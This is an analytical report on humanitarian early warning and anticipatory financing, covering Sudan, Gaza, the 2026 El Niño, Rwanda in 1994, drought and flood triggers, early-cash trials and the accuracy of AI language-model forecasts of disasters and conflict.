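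The warnings have continued. Global Issues' *Millions of lives at risk, warn UN food agencies* (2025) listed Sudan among six places at the highest risk of famine or catastrophic hunger. In June 2026 FAO and WFP again reported a risk of famine in 14 areas, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026), and 19.5 million Sudanese, 41 percent of the population, faced high levels of acute hunger. FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots*, published on 27 November, still lists 13 areas at risk. In two camps in South Darfur, malnutrition has already passed the famine threshold.

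Meanwhile, money has become scarcer. By FAO's figures, donors gave $5.1 billion in 2022 for food and nutrition in the five worst hotspots (Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, parts of Nigeria, and Yemen), but $2.0 billion in 2025. More money would help many Sudanese towns, but it could not have fed El Fasher during the siege.

In Gaza, the obstacle was even more clearly access. Israel let in no food for about 11 weeks from March 2025, and in May the IPC warned that the whole territory was at critical risk of famine. In August the IPC found famine in Gaza Governorate, a finding Israel rejected. Aid agencies had staff in Gaza and food waiting outside it, and the world's media were covering the crisis, so a lack of warning or publicity can't explain what happened. FAO calls the improvement since the October ceasefire fragile.

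These cases suggest that who should receive a warning depends on what is causing the crisis. A donor can respond by sending money. If the cause is a siege, the warning is useful mainly to governments with influence over the besieging force, and they may have reasons not to use that influence.

### The El Niño of 2026

Most of the countries that this year's El Niño threatens have no siege, so it tests the other explanations. El Niño tends to bring drought to southern Africa and Central America and floods to parts of East Africa. Forecasts were strong enough in March to trigger an early-aid plan in Honduras. By October the World Meteorological Organization expected the tropical Pacific to reach 3.8°C above average around the end of the year, possibly the strongest El Niño on record, according to Celeste Saulo's *El Niño and humanitarian action* (2026). (The organisation issues an El Niño alert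 at 0.5°C.)

In August, WFP estimated that El Niño could push 49 million more people into acute hunger (Global Issues, *Strengthening El Niño to push 49 million more people into acute hunger*, 2026). The estimate runs to the end of 2027, so nobody can check it yet (allAfrica, *At COP31, World Food Programme Urges Use of Innovative Finance*, 2026). Some of the damage has already happened in Central America, where the first growing season was the driest in four decades and many areas lost more than three-quarters of their crops.

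FAO and WFP asked for money early. On 18 June, FAO's *Bracing for El Niño* announced their joint appeal for $202 million to protect 8.8 million people in 22 countries. They could already cover 1.2 million of those people and needed another $167 million for the rest. Full funding would have come to about $23 a person.

The appeal had received about $40 million by 25 September, according to *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not* (Roberts, 2026), an article in an advocacy newsletter on hunger. It is unclear whether this includes the $35 million that the agencies apparently had at the launch. If it does, donors had added only about $5 million in three months. If it doesn't, they had supplied about a quarter of the missing $167 million. Norway alone gave 30 million kroner, or roughly $3 million, according to Norad's *Preventing the worst impacts of El Niño*.

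Other money was available:

- In October the UN's emergency relief chief, Tom Fletcher, released more than $50 million for 11 countries, as allAfrica's *UN Agencies Appeal for Help to Protect Weakest From Unprecedented El Niño* (2026) reports. He called the next two weeks critical.
- Oxfam counted about $450 million worldwide for preparing for and responding to this El Niño, by Roberts's account. For the El Niño of 2015–16, donors gave about $2 billion of the $5 billion requested. That total includes money given after harvests had failed, so the figure for 2026 may still rise a long way.
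- At COP31, the UN climate summit in November, no country pledged El Niño aid, according to Roberts (2026), in *COP31 Outcome*.

Honduras had $4 million set aside, and the March forecast triggered its release for a plan to protect up to 65,000 people. In September, with a second planting failing, the UN and its partners appealed for $60 million to help 538,000. The early plan worked as intended, but it was designed for about an eighth of the people who later needed help. Aid groups surveyed maize growers in the region's dry belt, including in El Salvador and Guatemala, and nearly all had lost their first harvest. Yet Roberts found that by early November only Honduras had a UN emergency appeal. He argues that people lose out when their government hasn't asked for help.

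Falling aid budgets and the lack of any political reward are more likely explanations for the shortage of money than doubt about the weather, which can't explain it, or terrorism law, which can't explain it in Honduras or Malawi. Donors also have a defensible reason to hold back, since people in Sudan are starving now and a donor with a fixed budget may save more lives there than by protecting next year's harvest in Malawi. Someone would have to check where the money went instead to find out whether donors made that choice. Total funding for the five worst hotspots had already fallen by 62 percent before this El Niño began, which suggests that not much of the money went to them.

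### Rwanda, 1994

Warnings of war can fail even when the people giving them are in the country. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general in command of UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, sent a cable to headquarters in New York. An informant had told him that a militia was registering all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital. The informant suspected the purpose was to kill them, and said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He also knew where the militia kept some of its weapons, and Dallaire planned to seize them within 36 hours.

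Headquarters refused to allow a raid because it thought this would exceed the peacekeepers' mandate. It told Dallaire to inform Rwanda's president and three Western embassies. The genocide began on 7 April and killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about 100 days. On 21 April the Security Council voted to withdraw most of the peacekeepers.

The UN had two of the things on Seal and Bailey's list, presence and access, with about 2,500 soldiers in the country. It lacked legal authority, or at least believed it did, and it lacked political support. Eighteen American soldiers had died in a raid in Somalia three months before the cable, and no major government wanted another mission like it.

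Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto study cases like this in their book *Warning about War*. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade someone, whose success depends partly on who gives it, how far the recipient trusts that person, and what else the recipient is dealing with. A government may reasonably doubt a campaign group that has warned of disaster many times, but believe a diplomat it has relied on for years. Meyer and his colleagues object to blaming every failure on decision-makers' lack of political will.

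The subject line of Dallaire's cable, now known as the "genocide fax", was a request to protect the informant. Dallaire wrote that he had some reservations about the informant's sudden change of heart and could not rule out a trap. He sent the cable to the UN's military adviser. Headquarters didn't pass it to the Security Council, so the warning never formally reached the governments that could have changed the mandate. A UN inquiry later criticised the decision not to pass it on.

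Better communication might not have been enough. Those governments had other sources, including their embassies in Kigali, and they reduced the peacekeeping force after the killing had begun in plain view. A badly worded cable doesn't easily explain that decision, and a lack of political will still looks like the larger part of the problem in Rwanda.

### The warnings nobody remembers

Researchers picked most of these cases because the disaster happened, which should make a reader suspicious. Ignored warnings are soon forgotten unless they prove right and lead to inquiries and books.

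Suppose donors receive 100 calibrated warnings, each giving a 20 percent chance of disaster, and ignore them all. Twenty disasters follow. An inquiry into those disasters will find a clear warning before each one, and may conclude that the donors' inaction was inexcusable. It won't look at the 80 warnings that weren't followed by disaster. In the earlier drought example, acting breaks even at exactly 20 percent, so ignoring all 100 warnings would have left the donors no worse off, on average, than acting on them.

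Wrong or doubtful warnings are easy to find. In March 2024 the IPC projected famine in northern Gaza by May, but in June its reviewers found that the evidence didn't show one, after food deliveries had increased. In late 2001 the head of USAID announced that famine in Afghanistan had been averted, but Bailey considers it unclear whether famine had ever been likely. In 2015 and 2016 many observers warned of genocide in Burundi, Rwanda's neighbour, and none followed. In each case the warning may have been a false alarm, or the catastrophe may have been prevented.

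The objection is weak for Somalia from May 2011. The rains had failed by then and people were already dying in large numbers, so donors didn't need a forecast to justify acting. The objection is stronger for March, when famine still depended on whether the coming rains would fail. But the agencies weren't asking donors to commit everything on the basis of one forecast. Donors could have started by funding cheap preparations, which are worthwhile even when the probability of famine is low.

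The decision on Rwanda, too, should be judged by what the cable justified in January, without knowledge of April. Tens of thousands of people had died in massacres in Burundi a few months earlier, so mass killing was a realistic danger, and the case for the raid didn't require anyone to foresee a genocide. Suppose the chance of 50,000 deaths was 10 percent, and that seizing weapons would have prevented 2 percent of them. The raid would have saved 100 lives on average (0.10 × 50,000 × 0.02). Headquarters had to weigh that against the lives of the peacekeepers and the risk that a failed raid would end the mission. These numbers are invented, and with different ones the refusal could look reasonable.

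The 2026 El Niño largely avoids the problem because the donors' response is already on record while most of the outcome is still unknown. Donors could create the same kind of evidence for every warning. Bailey recommends that agencies record each decision and the reasons for it, including decisions not to respond. If they also recorded the forecast probability at the time, an evaluator could later compare all the ignored warnings, including those that no crisis followed, with the warnings that led to action.

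## Agree on money and actions before the warning comes

A warning with a long lead time gives donors time to prepare, but also time to wait for someone else to pay. Bailey lists this among governments' reasons for delay. Anticipatory action is an attempt to remove the choice. Donors and agencies agree beforehand what they will do and set the money aside, and a forecast releases it before the crisis peaks.

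Such a plan needs three things:

- **a trigger**, which is a rule fixed in advance that releases the money when a forecast crosses a stated level;
- **funded actions**, each with a cost and a delivery time;
- **a named decision-maker**, who confirms that the forecast has met the trigger and starts the spending.

OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, releases money by default once a forecast passes the threshold, according to its *Scaling Up Anticipatory Action in Humanitarian Settings* (2020). Anyone who wants to withhold the money has to justify doing so, whereas aid workers in Somalia in 2011 had to argue for spending.

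### Somalia's drought plan, step by step

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) collects money from governments so that UN agencies can start work before an appeal has raised any. Its first anticipatory plan covered drought in Somalia. The trigger used projections from FEWS NET and the UN's Somali analysis unit. As OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Somalia* (2021) sets it out, CERF releases money if analysts project more than 20 percent of the population in Phase 3 or worse, and also project one of these:

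- a further 5 percent increase in that share;
- more than 2.5 percent of the population in Phase 4 or worse.

An earlier version, the *Anticipatory Action Plan For Drought in Somalia* (2020), joins the same conditions with "AND" and "OR" but no brackets. If analysts projected 15 percent of people in Phase 3 or worse, including 3 percent in Phase 4, the 2020 wording could be read as either releasing the money or withholding it. In both versions, "5 percent" could mean a rise from 20 to 25 percent or from 20 to 21. Two people who separately applied the rule to past projections would probably have found both problems before a drought exposed them.

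Once a projection meets the trigger, the 2020 plan sets out these steps:

1. The analysis unit alerts the humanitarian coordinator, the senior UN aid official in the country, who notifies OCHA's headquarters immediately.
2. Within a day, the coordinator decides whether the trigger is valid, after checking whether any local data contradict the forecast and whether drought is the main cause.
3. Over the next two days, the coordinator estimates how many people the drought will affect and what the response will cost, and asks the UN's emergency relief chief for a total sum.
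4. In another day or two, the coordinator and the agencies choose which actions and places come first.
5. In five days, OCHA's country office turns the plan into an application to CERF.

The work in Somalia should therefore take nine or ten days. The agencies have to choose among the actions on their list because the money covers only some of them. The water projects alone would cost about $47 million, while CERF released $15 million in 2020 and $20 million in 2021. Repairing boreholes costs $12 for each person served, and drilling new ones costs $80. Cash takes 30 days to deliver if the agency has already registered the recipients and up to 90 if it hasn't. Animal feed takes 120 days.

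Projections first met the trigger in June 2020, when 22 percent of Somalis were expected to be in Phase 3 or worse. The causes of the hunger were locusts, floods and Covid-19, but according to the plan, many of its actions are of little use unless drought is the main cause. The relief chief released $15 million anyway. This was defensible, since people were going hungry whatever the cause, but a trigger based on hunger can release money for actions designed for a different crisis. The plan was also unfinished, as the section on choosing recipients was blank in the version dated 23 June 2020 and was to be written after the first use.

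The next activation was for a real drought. In early 2021 analysts projected that 21.5 percent of the population would be in Phase 3 or worse between April and June, including 3.2 percent in Phase 4. CERF dates the allocation to 19 February but the release of funds to April, at least 41 days later, so the money arrived as the projected crisis was beginning. Animal feed ordered on 1 April would have arrived at the end of July. The money was still early for the drought as a whole, which lasted until 2023.

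CERF counts 661,166 people reached, at about $30 each. This count is generous because it includes 518,002 children, almost exactly the number staff screened for malnutrition (518,005). About 84,000 children received treatment for malnutrition, so screening may have been the only help many of the others got. The projects also built 28 boreholes and gave cash to 110,000 people.

CERF can move much faster. In October 2025, it activated its plan for Cuba within four minutes of the forecast meeting the trigger, five days before Hurricane Melissa made landfall (CERF, 2025). By then, CERF's list of plans no longer included Somalia.

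### Trials of early cash

The best-known evidence that acting early helps comes from Bangladesh. On 11 July 2020 a forecast of the Jamuna River's level met a trigger, and WFP sent 23,434 poor households enough money for about two weeks of food. More than half received it on 14 July. On average the cash arrived a week before the local flood peak, whereas in 2019 CERF's cash arrived 100 days after the peak.

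*The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,803 of these households and 2,235 comparison households on the same aid lists. The comparison households got nothing because WFP paid through a single mobile-money company and they had no working account with it.

| Outcome | No cash | Early cash |
|---|---|---|
| Went a full day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |
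| Moved livestock to safety beforehand | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate three meals the previous day, about three months later | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10, about three months later | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The largest effect is the least certain, because it depends on what a smaller group of people remembered five months after the flood. The final paper found that households with early cash were 62 percent less likely to go a day without eating, while a 2021 version of the study, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, found a 36 percent reduction. The households with working accounts were also slightly better educated. Education probably doesn't explain the results, because Pople and colleagues found similar effects on welfare among people with no schooling, but they had no data on income or wealth from before the flood.

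A more basic limit is that the other households received no cash from the programme. The study therefore shows that cash before a flood is better than no cash, but not whether it is better than the same cash later.

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) tested this by randomly assigning 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive cash either close to the flood's peak or at least a month after it. Households got $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. Before the later group was paid, the share of households with acceptable diets was 4.2 percentage points higher in the early group. The early group also scored 2.4 percent higher on WFP's food consumption score, which measures how varied and nutritious a household's food is. Their life satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher, about the same difference as in the 2020 study.

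The differences disappeared once both groups had their money. Early cash was worth more overall because the early group was better off for a few weeks and no worse off afterwards. But the gain was modest, with about four more households in every 100 having an acceptable diet for those few weeks.

In Nepal, even the early cash mostly arrived after the flood peaked, with 46 percent arriving three days after the peak. An agency that could pay that quickly might have done as well without a forecast. We also can't learn about false alarms from the trial, because WFP chose all the recipients before the flood and a flood did come. But a false alarm wastes less if the aid is cash rather than sandbags, because the money still goes to poor households.

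Trials of early aid for slower disasters, such as drought, are more relevant to famine. In Niger, the government's trigger is a satellite-based index of whether crops have had enough water. If the index ends the growing season at least 10 percent below its long-term median, drought-affected households get cash three to five months earlier than usual, according to the World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash*. *The Earlier the Better* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that compared large payments before the hungry season with ordinary aid during it. Families paid early were better off before and during the hungry season, but not afterwards, and the early money had no visible effect on how they made a living.

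A trial in Niger by the aid group Concern Worldwide was less encouraging. It tested whether starting cash payments two months earlier would reduce acute malnutrition in young children, one of the measures that define a famine. Families' access to food improved for a while, but there was no evidence that the earlier payments reduced malnutrition.

In Mongolia, results depended on who received the money. Researchers gave randomly chosen herders an average of $236 during the extreme winter of 2020–21 (Kraehnert, Mogge and Roeckert, 2025, trial registration). *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in the Context of Weather Disasters* (Mogge, Röckert and Krähnert, 2025) reports no significant effect across all herders, but those who had started with small herds did have more animals about seven months later.

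In north-east Nigeria, where an insurgency continues, the IRC found in its own randomized trial that people who received cash before a flood prepared and invested more than people who received it after the peak. This shows that anticipatory cash can work in a country at war, although the shock was a flood rather than the conflict itself, and recipients could still buy things.

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, has used AI flood forecasts to trigger payments. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) reports that the charity paid more than 4,600 people $105 each, and that their incomes then more than doubled and their food insecurity fell by 90 percent. The article mentions no comparison group. The trials that had one found much smaller effects, so most of the improvement probably came from other causes, such as the end of the flood or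 the next harvest.

None of these trials measured whether early aid prevents deaths in a famine. A single payment can support a household through a flood that lasts weeks, but it may not be enough in a famine, which develops over many months. In a besieged city, cash may only raise the price of the remaining food.

### Triggers that failed

African Risk Capacity (ARC), an agency of the African Union, insures governments against drought. Its software uses satellite rainfall data to estimate how badly crops have suffered, how many people need help and what helping them will cost. If the estimated cost passes a level set in the policy, ARC pays. The payment is fast because nobody has to count hungry people first.

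Malawi paid about $5 million for drought insurance from African Risk Capacity (ARC) for the 2015–16 season. The rains failed, and in April 2016 the president declared an emergency. Assessors found that about 6.5 million people, more than a third of the population, would need food aid. ARC's software estimated about 21,000, so Malawi was due no payout.

An investigation found that many farmers had planted maize that ripens faster than the variety in the model. Maize needs the most water around flowering, so the software had compared the rainfall with the wrong weeks of the crop's growth. ARC corrected the assumption and agreed to pay about $8 million. The money came in January 2017, nine months after the president's declaration, and covered about 2 percent of the estimated $395 million cost of the response. A survey of what farmers had planted would have been a cheap way to find the error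 before the season began.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds relied on accurate data, but their trigger was too slow. The Bank sold $320 million of them in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and other contracts brought the total cover to $425 million. Investors earned high interest, which donors helped to pay. If an outbreak met the conditions, the investors would lose money and poor countries would receive it.

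Ebola returned in August 2018, in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, and killed almost 2,300 people. The bonds paid nothing, because the conditions required at least 20 deaths in a second country and only a few people died in Uganda. (A separate cash fund in the same scheme did pay for part of the response.)

For Covid-19, the conditions for payment included a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak and evidence that cases were still growing. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The World Bank confirmed on 17 April that the outbreak had met the conditions, by which time about 150,000 people had died worldwide. The bonds then paid $196 million to 64 countries, about $3 million each. The Bank later dropped its plans for a second bond issue.

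The conditions were strict because investors would have demanded even more interest to cover outbreaks that might soon die out. But the conditions required proof that an epidemic was already large, so the bonds could not pay for the early containment that was supposed to justify them.

The Famine Action Mechanism never had a test of its own. The UN, the World Bank and the Red Cross announced it in September 2018. Their partners Google, Microsoft and Amazon were to help build Artemis, a set of machine-learning models whose forecasts of food crises would trigger early funding. The World Bank's two food-crisis models of 2020 came out of this work.

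*Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action*, by Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, links the mechanism to the $15 million released for Somalia in June 2020. But human analysts made the projections that triggered the release, and the money came from CERF, which had existed since 2005. The section on World Bank money in the Somalia plan is one line saying it will be added later.

The partners do not seem to have announced an end to the mechanism, or to have shown that a machine-learning forecast ever triggered a payout through it. Advance finance for food crises continued in other forms, including the national preparedness plan through which Somalia received $50 million from the Bank in 2026. Building the models was probably easier than getting someone to promise money based on their forecasts.

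### How a change of data moves the trigger

A trigger can also start working differently even if nobody has changed its rule. The Somali Red Crescent's drought plan releases money only if the past 12 months have been unusually dry and FEWS NET projects severe enough hunger. According to ReliefWeb, the Red Cross set aside about 157,000 Swiss francs for preparation and 373,000 for early action. Anticipation Hub reports that the plan was activated in January 2025, just as FEWS NET went offline, and the partners had to consider using IPC projections instead.

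Seyffer and colleagues compared the two sources in Somalia from 2017 to 2025, using the same five phases and the same districts.

| | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Average phase, current assessments | 2.26 | 2.28 |
| Average phase, projections | 2.43 | 2.30 |
| Projections that matched the later assessment | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Projections that were too severe | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Projections that were not severe enough | 11.6% | 13.6% |

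FEWS NET's and the IPC's projections look similar on average but differ at the extremes, which most triggers depend on. In some southern and central districts, FEWS NET projected Phase 4 or worse in 20 to 30 percent of months, and the IPC in no more than 10 percent. Over nine years, a trigger set at Phase 4 would have been met in about 22 to 32 months using FEWS NET's projections and in at most 11 using the IPC's.

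FEWS NET's projections in the test looked four to eight months ahead and most of the IPC's only two to five, so the IPC had the easier task and these figures don't show which source is better. When either source projected Phase 4, a lower phase followed more often than Phase 4 did. Under the cost rule, a Phase 4 projection can still be a worthwhile trigger if the aid is cheap enough.

An agency that has to switch data sources can keep the trigger's frequency roughly the same by changing the threshold. Suppose a rule based on FEWS NET was met in five of the past 20 seasons, but the same rule applied to IPC data was met in only one. The agency can look for a lower IPC threshold that was passed in five seasons, and check that those five include the worst droughts. It should do this when it writes the plan, and include the backup source and its threshold in the plan. The backup may still have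 gaps. Seyffer and colleagues could find no district-level IPC data for June 2021 to July 2022, much of the first year of Somalia's worst recent drought.

### Why so few triggers cover war

In November 2025 CERF had 25 anticipatory plans in place or in preparation. Nine were for drought, eight for tropical storms, six for floods, two for cholera and none for conflict.

Weak forecasts are one reason. A plan for a new war needs a forecast that war will break out. Even if a model sounds excellent, fewer than one in 100 of its local warnings about peaceful places may be correct, which is far too few to justify releasing $5 million. Forecasts of displacement in existing wars are better. By the rough estimate above, a trigger based on the Danish Refugee Council's AHEAD model would have caught about seven of every 12 large rises in displacement.

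Politics would be an obstacle even with better forecasts. According to CERF, the UN's coordinator in a country requests a CERF plan and then develops it with the government and others. A government can sign a plan for floods without embarrassment, but it is much less likely to sign one that releases money when a model predicts that its own army will attack a province. Publishing such a forecast could also frighten people into fleeing or give the army a reason to move in.

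The parties to a war could also manipulate the trigger, whereas nobody can reduce rainfall to obtain aid. An armed group that taxes aid deliveries could stage a few attacks to bring in aid. A government that wanted to keep aid out of a rebel area could stop reporters and assessors from recording what happens there.

Hunger triggers are open to some of the same pressure. Lentz and her colleagues found that IPC assessments often put the share of people in Phase 3 or worse just below 20 percent, and Somalia's plan uses that threshold for the whole country. If money depends on crossing it, analysts may be pressed to put the figure above or below it. Requiring a second, outside measure such as rainfall, as the Red Crescent's plan does, makes manipulation harder, but it also means that a famine caused by a siege would not release the money.

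A practical alternative is to plan for a consequence of war that agencies can measure. CERF released $750,000 five times between 2022 and 2025 under its cholera plan for the Democratic Republic of Congo. One release was for North Kivu, a province with a long-running war. The trigger didn't require anyone to predict the fighting or say who had caused it.

### Automatic release or human judgement

Releasing money automatically protects officials from blame for a false alarm, because they only followed the rule. This matters if fear of blame would otherwise make them wait until they are nearly certain. But an automatic rule can't adjust when farmers have planted a different kind of maize from the one it was designed for.

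The cost rule shows when a veto helps. In the drought example, aid costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of losses if the drought comes, so acting saves money on average when the probability of drought is above 20 percent. Suppose an official cancels 30 releases of aid that forecasts had triggered, and is right about 20 of them because no drought comes. The cancellations save $300 million in aid but allow $500 million of losses in the ten droughts that do come. To break even, the official would have to be right about four out of five cancellations, rather than two out of three.

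The same calculation favours letting officials release money when the trigger has not been met, because they need to be right only slightly more than one time in five. CERF did this in May 2025, when it paid for supplies in South Sudan ahead of forecast floods without a formal plan there. Niger's government can also release the cash based on the region's regular food assessments if the satellite index misses an emergency, according to the World Bank's *Responding faster to droughts with satellites and adaptive social protection in Niger*.

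A good plan would therefore make it easier to add a release than to cancel one. Somalia's plan does nearly the opposite, because the coordinator must first ask whether any data in the country contradict the forecast, and some nearly always will. The plan would be safer if it stated how strong the contrary evidence must be to cancel a release, and released the money unless the coordinator objected in writing within a day.

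Insurance leaves less room for judgement because investors price it on fixed conditions. ARC corrected its model and paid Malawi, but only after months of investigation. A government that buys this insurance should also keep some money it can spend without the insurer's agreement.

### How much money is ready

By mid-November 2025, CERF had committed $124.7 million to its 25 plans, which cover about 5.6 million people in 20 countries. CERF estimates that it provided about half of the world's pre-arranged money for anticipatory action in 2024, which would put the world total at roughly $250 million. Donors gave more than $35 billion in humanitarian aid that year, so less than 1 percent was arranged in advance for anticipatory action.

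Most of that money stays unspent in a given year. CERF designs its triggers for shocks that happen once every three to five years, so it should expect to pay out between $25 million and $42 million a year. In 2025 it had paid $38 million by mid-November. It can therefore promise more than it keeps in cash, as an insurer does.

This works only if the disasters don't all come at once. The nine drought plans total almost $60 million, and a strong El Niño could activate several of them in the same year. CERF's income fell from $624 million in 2020 to a projected $410 million in 2025. CERF has engaged a broker to look into insurance against such a year, but the policy would need its own trigger, which could fail to match the real losses, as Malawi's did.

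## Judge a catastrophe forecast made by a general-purpose AI model

Most early-aid plans rely on a forecasting system built for one purpose, such as predicting a river's level. A general-purpose language model can give a probability for almost any event within minutes, including events that no specialised system covers. Before acting on that probability, an agency needs to know how accurate the model's forecasts usually are, and whether any of its past forecasts were about disasters.

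### Close to the best human forecasters

The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. All its questions are about the future, so no model can have learned the answers in training. According to *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), ForecastBench collects new questions every day from nine sources. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from datasets such as share prices and ACLED's conflict records.

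In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly working alone, whereas they normally work in teams and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

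Another problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's current price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than if they had repeated the price. None clearly beat the price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

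The benchmark's own basic models scored 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering "50 percent" scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models couldn't search the news, so a system like Cassi's would probably lose less without a price. But someone who asks about famine in one district of Sudan will rarely have a market price to give the model.

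The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a more recent comparison. In each tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as the ten best AI bots, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. The table gives the bot team's scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bots' score against the professionals |
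|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to show that the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

The bots were imperfectly calibrated, at least in earlier tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, reports that a standard statistical correction improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. That is a modest gain, given that always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25.

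### Few of the questions test forecasts of disaster

Typical questions in the spring tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares, according to Metaculus. The categories included pandemics and nuclear risk, but all the questions would resolve within about five months, and few catastrophes happen in so short a time.

ForecastBench has many questions about unlikely events. Dominus found that the market price was within five points of 0 or 100 percent on half of the market questions. But mistakes about such events barely change the Brier score. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 percent, a forecaster who says 5 percent worsens their expected score by only (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016. An agency that used the forecast would overestimate the benefit of acting by a factor of five.

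*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used simulated worlds because real disasters are scarce. One was a city-building game in which disasters sometimes strike. The researchers paused each city, gave 24 language models a report on its condition and asked what would happen next. They then replayed each city's future 1,000 times to find the true probabilities.

The 940 events with a true probability of 5 percent or less had an average true probability of 1.5 percent. The models' average forecasts for these events were all too high, ranging from 5 to 30 percent. None of the 24 models did better than always answering "5 percent", although 16 beat a base rate taken from other cities.

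The test makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Lee and colleagues picked these events because their true probability was low, so most errors had to be overestimates, and the 5 percent rule was chosen with the range already known. They also ran most models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. More capable models overestimated less, so today's best systems may do better.

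Even so, errors of this size would be expensive. Suppose a step costs $1 million and prevents $20 million of losses if a disaster comes. Taking it saves money on average when the chance of disaster is above 5 percent. If a model forecasts a 15 percent chance in 100 cases where the true chance is 1.5 percent, an agency that acts every time will spend $100 million to prevent about $30 million of losses.

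Models also have trouble forecasting fast growth that may suddenly stop, as in an epidemic. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of such growth than less capable ones. The more capable models did better when growth was steady, even if a crash followed. When forecasting Brazil's inflation in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

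In their later study, Lee and colleagues found the opposite error, forecasts that were too low. In long-range forecasts for a strategy game, 56 percent of outcomes exceeded a level that at most 25 percent should have exceeded. Forecasts of past measles outbreaks in the United States were also too low. The two studies' findings can both be true if models usually forecast slightly too low and occasionally far too high. A user therefore can't correct the forecasts by raising or lowering them all.

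### Two tests on war

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4's forecasts of conflict one month ahead in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran between 2020 and 2024. The researchers converted GPT-4's death estimates into four labels: escalation, stable conflict, de-escalation and peace. When given no news, GPT-4 got the label right 46 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the country.

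A forecaster who gave the same label every month would have done as well as GPT-4. In Somalia, GPT-4's recall averaged exactly one-third across three labels, the score a forecaster gets by catching every case of one label and none of the others. The scores for the other four countries fit the same pattern.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 news summaries and recent death counts. Its average error fell from 176 to 97 deaths a month in Iran and from 218 to 94 in Israel, but did not fall in the other three countries. The result for Israel is doubtful because the paper lists the same scores for LLaMA-2, a weaker model, without news. One set is probably a copying error.

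*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, August 2026) used more cases and a clearer question. It gave models 60 days of evidence about a war and asked whether deaths in the next two weeks would exceed the recent level by more than 30 percent. Deaths rose that much in 65 (21 percent) of the 310 cases, which came from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine.

They compared six ways of questioning the model Llama 3.3. In the best one, the model named the main reason for its uncertainty, such as conflicting sources, and then followed an instruction matched to that reason. The main measure was the F₁ score, which gives precision (P) and recall (R) equal weight:

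F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The table adds a rule that always warns. The published scores imply the numbers of warnings.

| Forecaster | Warnings | Correct warnings | Precision | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, asked once | about 115 | 25 | 22% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3, best method | about 167 | 44 | 26% | 0.38 |
| Always warn | 310 | 65 | 21% | 0.35 |

When the researchers asked the model only once, its warnings were hardly more accurate than random ones. The best method caught 44 escalations, while the same number of random warnings would have caught about 35. It was the only one of the six methods to beat a rule of always warning. Its advantage over simply asking the model to reflect disappeared in a further test on 12 other countries.

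The probabilities were no more useful than a constant forecast of 21 percent, which would have had a Brier score of 0.166. All six methods scored 0.165 or 0.166.

Both studies used models released by 2024, and the Metaculus results suggest that newer models forecast much better. Rerunning the old cases cannot confirm this, because a newer model may have learned the outcomes in training. Researchers should instead have it forecast the coming months and again compare it with the simple rules. Success would still show only that the model can forecast changes in existing wars, which is easier than forecasting new wars.

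### What one outcome says about Iran

An AI forecasting system at RAND, an American research organisation, put the chance that Iran's regime would collapse by the end of 2026 at 20 percent. When the year ends, the Brier score can measure how close that probability was to the outcome, rather than simply marking the forecast right or wrong. The table shows how it would score beside two invented forecasts.

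| Forecast | Score if the regime survives | Score if it collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.90 |
| 20% (RAND) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

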